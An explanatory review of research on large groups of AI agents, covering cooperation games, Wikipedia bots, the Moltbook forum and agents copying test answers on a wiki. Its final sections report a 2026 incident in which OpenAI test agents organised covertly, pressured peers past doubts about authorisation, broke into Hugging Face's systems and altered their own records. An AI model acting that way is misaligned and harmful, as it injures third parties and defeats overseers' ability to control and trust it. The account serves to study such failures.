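Price competition is a social dilemma for sellers, in which each gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. Agents that keep prices high escape this dilemma at their customers' expense. In other social dilemmas, cooperation harms nobody. For example, if many AI assistants share an online service, each may get more done by sending requests as fast as it can, but the service slows down for everyone if they all do.

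Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three such games. In the public goods game, each agent has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all n agents. If c agents contribute, an agent receives

2c/n + 1 if it keeps its unit, or 2c/n if it contributes

Each agent gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. An agent that keeps its unit while all the others contribute gets 2 × 3/4 + 1 = 2.5 in a group of four, and 2 × 63/64 + 1, or about 2.97, in a group of 64.

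In the collective risk game, every agent receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and those that don't contribute also keep 1. The group therefore does best when exactly half contribute. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that grows back, and each can take a small share or one twice as large. If everyone takes the large share in the first round, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

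Willis and colleagues asked each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The prompt called for either a collective or a selfish attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each game, 9,216 in total. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256. Each program received the number of others that had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones.

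When all the strategies in a group came from one model, no model did best in every game. In the public goods game, Gemini groups did well even if every member was selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies often contributed until the final round. Claude and GPT groups did much worse once collective strategies fell to about 40% of the group, and groups of selfish GPT strategies earned almost the lowest total possible. In the collective risk game, Claude groups needed about 40% collective strategies to do well, GPT groups 45% and Gemini groups 50%. In the common pool game, Gemini groups of four did well with any mixture of selfish and collective strategies, but groups of 64 reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, even when every strategy was collective. Collective strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size.

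### Why selfish strategies spread in large groups

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change their assistant's model and attitude. In each generation, every assistant played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared results with a randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user's assistant had earned more. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare uses the same scale, from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

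| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, users with selfish GPT assistants made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common pool game, selfish Claude assistants had the largest share, at 38%.

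The payoffs in the public goods game explain part of the difference between small and large groups. In a group of n agents, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 2/n from its own contribution, so its net loss is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Large groups also respond less to any one member. Under many collective strategies, an agent contributes only if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of four, one selfish agent reduces the number of contributors among another agent's three partners from three to two, which may be enough to make that agent stop contributing. The selfish agent then loses too. In a group of 64, the number falls from 63 to 62, and few strategies would have an agent stop contributing in response.

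Willis and colleagues suggest another reason. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of collective agents, whose high earnings attract imitators. If half the population is collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four, but practically never in groups of 64. Chance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the results barely changed when each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should even out such luck.

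In the simulation, users who ask for selfish strategies often earn more than their neighbours, so others have good reason to copy them, even though the copying leaves almost everyone worse off. Because the prompts asked for selfish strategies, the simulation does not show that the models are selfish by default.

### What could sustain cooperation?

The agents in this study cannot talk, recognise one another or punish a particular offender. Experiments that allow some of these things have had better results. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) let language-model agents discuss how much to take from a shared resource, and the agents overused it more when they could not talk. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) told agents how their partners had treated others, a simple form of reputation. Groups running on Claude 3.5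 Sonnet learned to cooperate, and did even better when agents could give up some of their own resources to punish one another. Groups running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit from punishment.

More capable models do not necessarily cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents in a public goods game the option of punishing others. Some conventional models kept contributions high, while models trained to reason at length often let others contribute instead. All three experiments used older models and groups much smaller than 64, so it is unclear whether the same mechanisms would work among hundreds of agents.

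Agents that run fixed code cannot talk to one another, and although they can react to earlier rounds, they cannot rewrite a strategy that fails. Because the agents are anonymous, one can punish a selfish agent only by withholding its contribution from everybody. The simulated users also care only about earnings, whereas real users may stay loyal to a product or dislike the trouble of switching. The results are therefore probably too pessimistic for agents that know one another and can negotiate. They are more relevant to assistants that share a service without ever being in contact. A practical advantage of fixed code is that a developer can read a strategy and reject it before any agent uses it.

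## What have large groups of machines done outside the laboratory?

Groups of machines have edited an encyclopaedia, filled an online forum with posts and helped one another cheat on tests. It is harder to tell how much of this came from their interaction, because nobody can rerun the events with the machines kept apart. People also write the instructions for many of these machines and sometimes post under their names.

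### Wikipedia's editing bots

Volunteers run programs called bots that do routine work on Wikipedia, such as repairing links and removing vandalism. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions during the site's first ten years. On the English edition, a bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average, while a human editor undid other people's edits about three times. Some pairs of bots continued to undo each other's edits for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even harmless bots can end up in lasting conflict when nobody coordinates them.

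Geiger and Halfaker (2017) re-analysed these reversals using the comments that bots leave with their edits, and found that most were routine maintenance. The original count included any edit that restored an earlier version of a page, whatever the reason. For example, if a page called "UK" sends readers to "United Kingdom" and an editor renames that article "Britain", a bot updates the "UK" page to match. If someone later restores the old name, another bot changes the "UK" page back, and the count includes this as one bot undoing the other's work. Many other reversals concerned links between language editions, which bots had to update as articles changed. Real conflicts, in which two bots followed incompatible rules, were rare.

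In the renaming example, both bots react to people, not to each other. The reversals happened, but most are poor evidence of conflict between machines.

### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, works like the discussion site Reddit but is meant only for AI agents. They post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics, while people watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and each has an owner who writes its instructions.

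*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the first eight months of the forum Moltbook, with about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 185,000 active agents. The paper set aside posts that spam programs had flooded, which were only 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments. Moltbook had reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them.

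What remained resembled a human forum in several ways. Most posts got little attention, a few got a great deal, and a small number of communities received most of the posts. Interest faded much as it does on Twitter. Each half hour, the number of comments on a post grew by a percentage roughly inversely proportional to the post's age.

Voting differed from the pattern on Reddit. Average upvotes grew in proportion to n^0.79, where n is the number of comments on a post. A post with ten times as many comments therefore had about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, voting that stops early or contentious topics could explain the difference. None did, and the cause is unknown.

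The agents also rarely held long exchanges. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three deep, and larger discussions were wider but hardly any deeper. This analysis excludes posts with 100 or more comments, which account for about 62% of all comments.

The similarities are weak evidence that agents socialise as people do. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by votes, and such a feed tends to concentrate attention whether its readers are people or agents.

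### Were people behind the viral posts?

In Moltbook's first days, agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to investigate whether people were behind such episodes. An OpenClaw agent normally wakes on a schedule, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, and decides whether to post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any moment, which should make its timing less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

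CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify.

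Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes. None came from a clearly autonomous agent. The posts that started Crustafarianism, the talk of machine consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency came from irregular posters. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle range. A fifth theme, agents' fondness for the phrase "my human", echoed wording in Moltbook's instructions to agents. The origin of the secret-language posts was unclear.

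The timing method has serious weaknesses. An agent that wakes every four hours but often decides not to post will look irregular without any human help. An outage can have the same effect. For example, twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours give a value of about 1.5 if the long gap is included. A person can also schedule posts at regular intervals, and an agent that posts regularly may be following its owner's instruction to preach a religion.

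Li's main check on the method relies on a security breach that, by Li's count, took Moltbook offline for 44 hours. Afterwards, owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that irregular posters returned first, making up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours, and treats this as confirmation that people were directing them. But elsewhere Li says that regular posters increased after the outage because scheduled agents needed no new login and returned before the owners did. These accounts contradict each other, so the outage does little to validate the method.

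Chance could also explain the absence of autonomous originators. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six. Since 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, four classifiable agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

Li also collects more persuasive evidence about particular episodes. Journalists at 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li first collected, often commenting on the same post within seconds of one another. Nobody has established what share of Moltbook's content people directed, but its most famous episodes are not good evidence of spontaneous machine culture.

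### Did the agents form norms?

Researchers disagree about whether more ordinary social rules developed on Moltbook. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoltNet* that they did. They grouped similar posts in 189 communities and asked a language model whether each group followed a recognisable pattern. In 130 communities (68.8%), at least one group did. The researchers also studied reactions when posts creating digital tokens flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on one day in February. In communities devoted to other subjects, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. Manik and Wang (2026) similarly found in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* that potentially risky instructions were more likely to draw replies enforcing norms.

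Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which examined whether taking part in the forum changed what an agent wrote. The average content of posts soon stabilised, but individual agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No agent kept its influence for long, and agents did not agree on which members were influential.

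The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Feng and colleagues looked for patterns in a community, while Li and colleagues looked for changes in its members. A language model trained on many human forums can follow a forum's usual format and complain about spam from its first day, without learning either from other agents. These habits are conventions only if members keep to them because the others do, and Li and colleagues' test comes closer to checking for that.

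One finding does conflict directly. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, which would mean they adapted to feedback. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. This share will be high for any agent whose most popular post happened to come early, so it does not establish that upvotes caused the later posts.

### Test agents on a public wiki

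A less famous case gives a better measure of how much agents take from one another. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made about 15,000 edits to small German wikis, websites that anyone can edit. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions. Agents that were further along wrote down the questions and their answers for those behind, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, so one batch of agents could pass things on to the next only through the wiki pages.

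Four independent researchers published the full record in September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) later reported that the researchers had found similar activity on other websites, before and after the period they first described.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used the record to reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote. The study covered 1,201 usernames, which correspond roughly to agents. Agents generally chose an option about as often as it appeared among those they could see. If a fifth of the last thirty usernames contained "Scout", for example, about a fifth of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs.

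For wording, they separated copying from habit. Let A and B be two ways of writing the same thing, and let ρ be the share of A among the examples an agent can see. The probability that it writes A is

P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and μ_B is the reverse. These two numbers capture the agent's own habits. The factor 1 − μ_A − μ_B measures how strongly its choice depends on what others have written. It averaged 0.91 for terms that the agents had coined on the wiki, but 0.72 for matters such as capitalisation and number formats, where the model had habits of its own.

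Copying also explains why agents gathered on a few pages. In a simulation, each newcomer either started a page, with probability 0.26, or picked one at random from the last 100 edits. Each edit moved a page to the top of the list, so recently used pages attracted more edits. The simulation predicted that 2.8% of pages would attract at least 20 usernames, and the actual figure was 3.1%. The simulated agents did not prefer popular pages, so the similar concentration of attention on Moltbook need not mean that agents there prefer popular posts.

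De Marzo and colleagues could not observe what the agents read, only what was visible. The title of their study is also too strong. Copying explains well where the agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they phrased their messages, but not why the first agents decided to help strangers with a test.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests organised on a larger scale. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent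 six days at OpenAI examining the records.

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in storage that the agents shared. Other agents found the request and added messages, and within three hours 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 times. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier meeting places like this one, dating back to May. The company had erased one of them only days before, while repairing the storage. They often began when an agent left a note as a memory aid and others realised that they could use the same place to communicate.

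This beginning resembles stigmergy, since an ant's scent trail also guides whichever ant finds it next. But the agents soon began to converse, addressing about 25,000 messages to particular recipients. They also developed conventions, such as starting nearly every message with the same two letters. One agent created a personal mailbox that nobody used, another created its own about five hours later, and other agents then copied the practice.

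#### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task but a much larger budget for working on it. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Other agents specialised in particular parts of the attack, or recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own test but give the other agents useful information.

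In the laboratory experiments on conformity, agents lost nothing by agreeing with the group. Here, some agents volunteered to give up their own chance of passing, though many of them believed they had already spoiled that chance and so had little to lose. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed under pressure, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

#### How goals spread

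Agents also took on goals outside their tasks. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent posted a discovery that others could use. Many recognised that the attack was not part of their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a dataset. The agent that had proposed the plan then dropped it.

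Agents probably joined mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than because other agents pressured them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the scoring, while 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, but if they are roughly right, most agents learned from the board about an opportunity they already had a reason to take.

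#### Where coordination failed

Agents tried to avoid interfering with one another by posting "HOLD" to ask others to wait and by inviting vetoes before risky steps. This sometimes worked. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after the countdown ended without objections. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and others ignored requests to pause or overwrote work that another agent had asked them to leave alone. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, although at least one recipient trusted a signature without checking it.

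The largest failure was that the whole group shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score the test. Agents repeated it on the board and kept working for days to meet a requirement that did not exist. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

#### How much came from interaction?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But the agents were very similar. About 95% ran on the same internal research model, and OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many near-identical agents facing the same kind of obstacle will have similar ideas without any contact, as the two separate inventions of the mailbox illustrate.

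OpenAI believes that the agents organised without being told to because the habit of communicating generalised from multi-agent training, in which it lets some agents delegate work and exchange messages through approved tools. It found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because attempts at complex cheating also increased during training. Comparing the model with one trained without multi-agent tasks would be a better test.

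The investigators did not study the training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. They also could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Some agents had communicated elsewhere, and some had altered small parts of their own records. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. They warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or presented the agents' reasoning too charitably. The counts are more reliable than the accounts of motives. After tracing a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.
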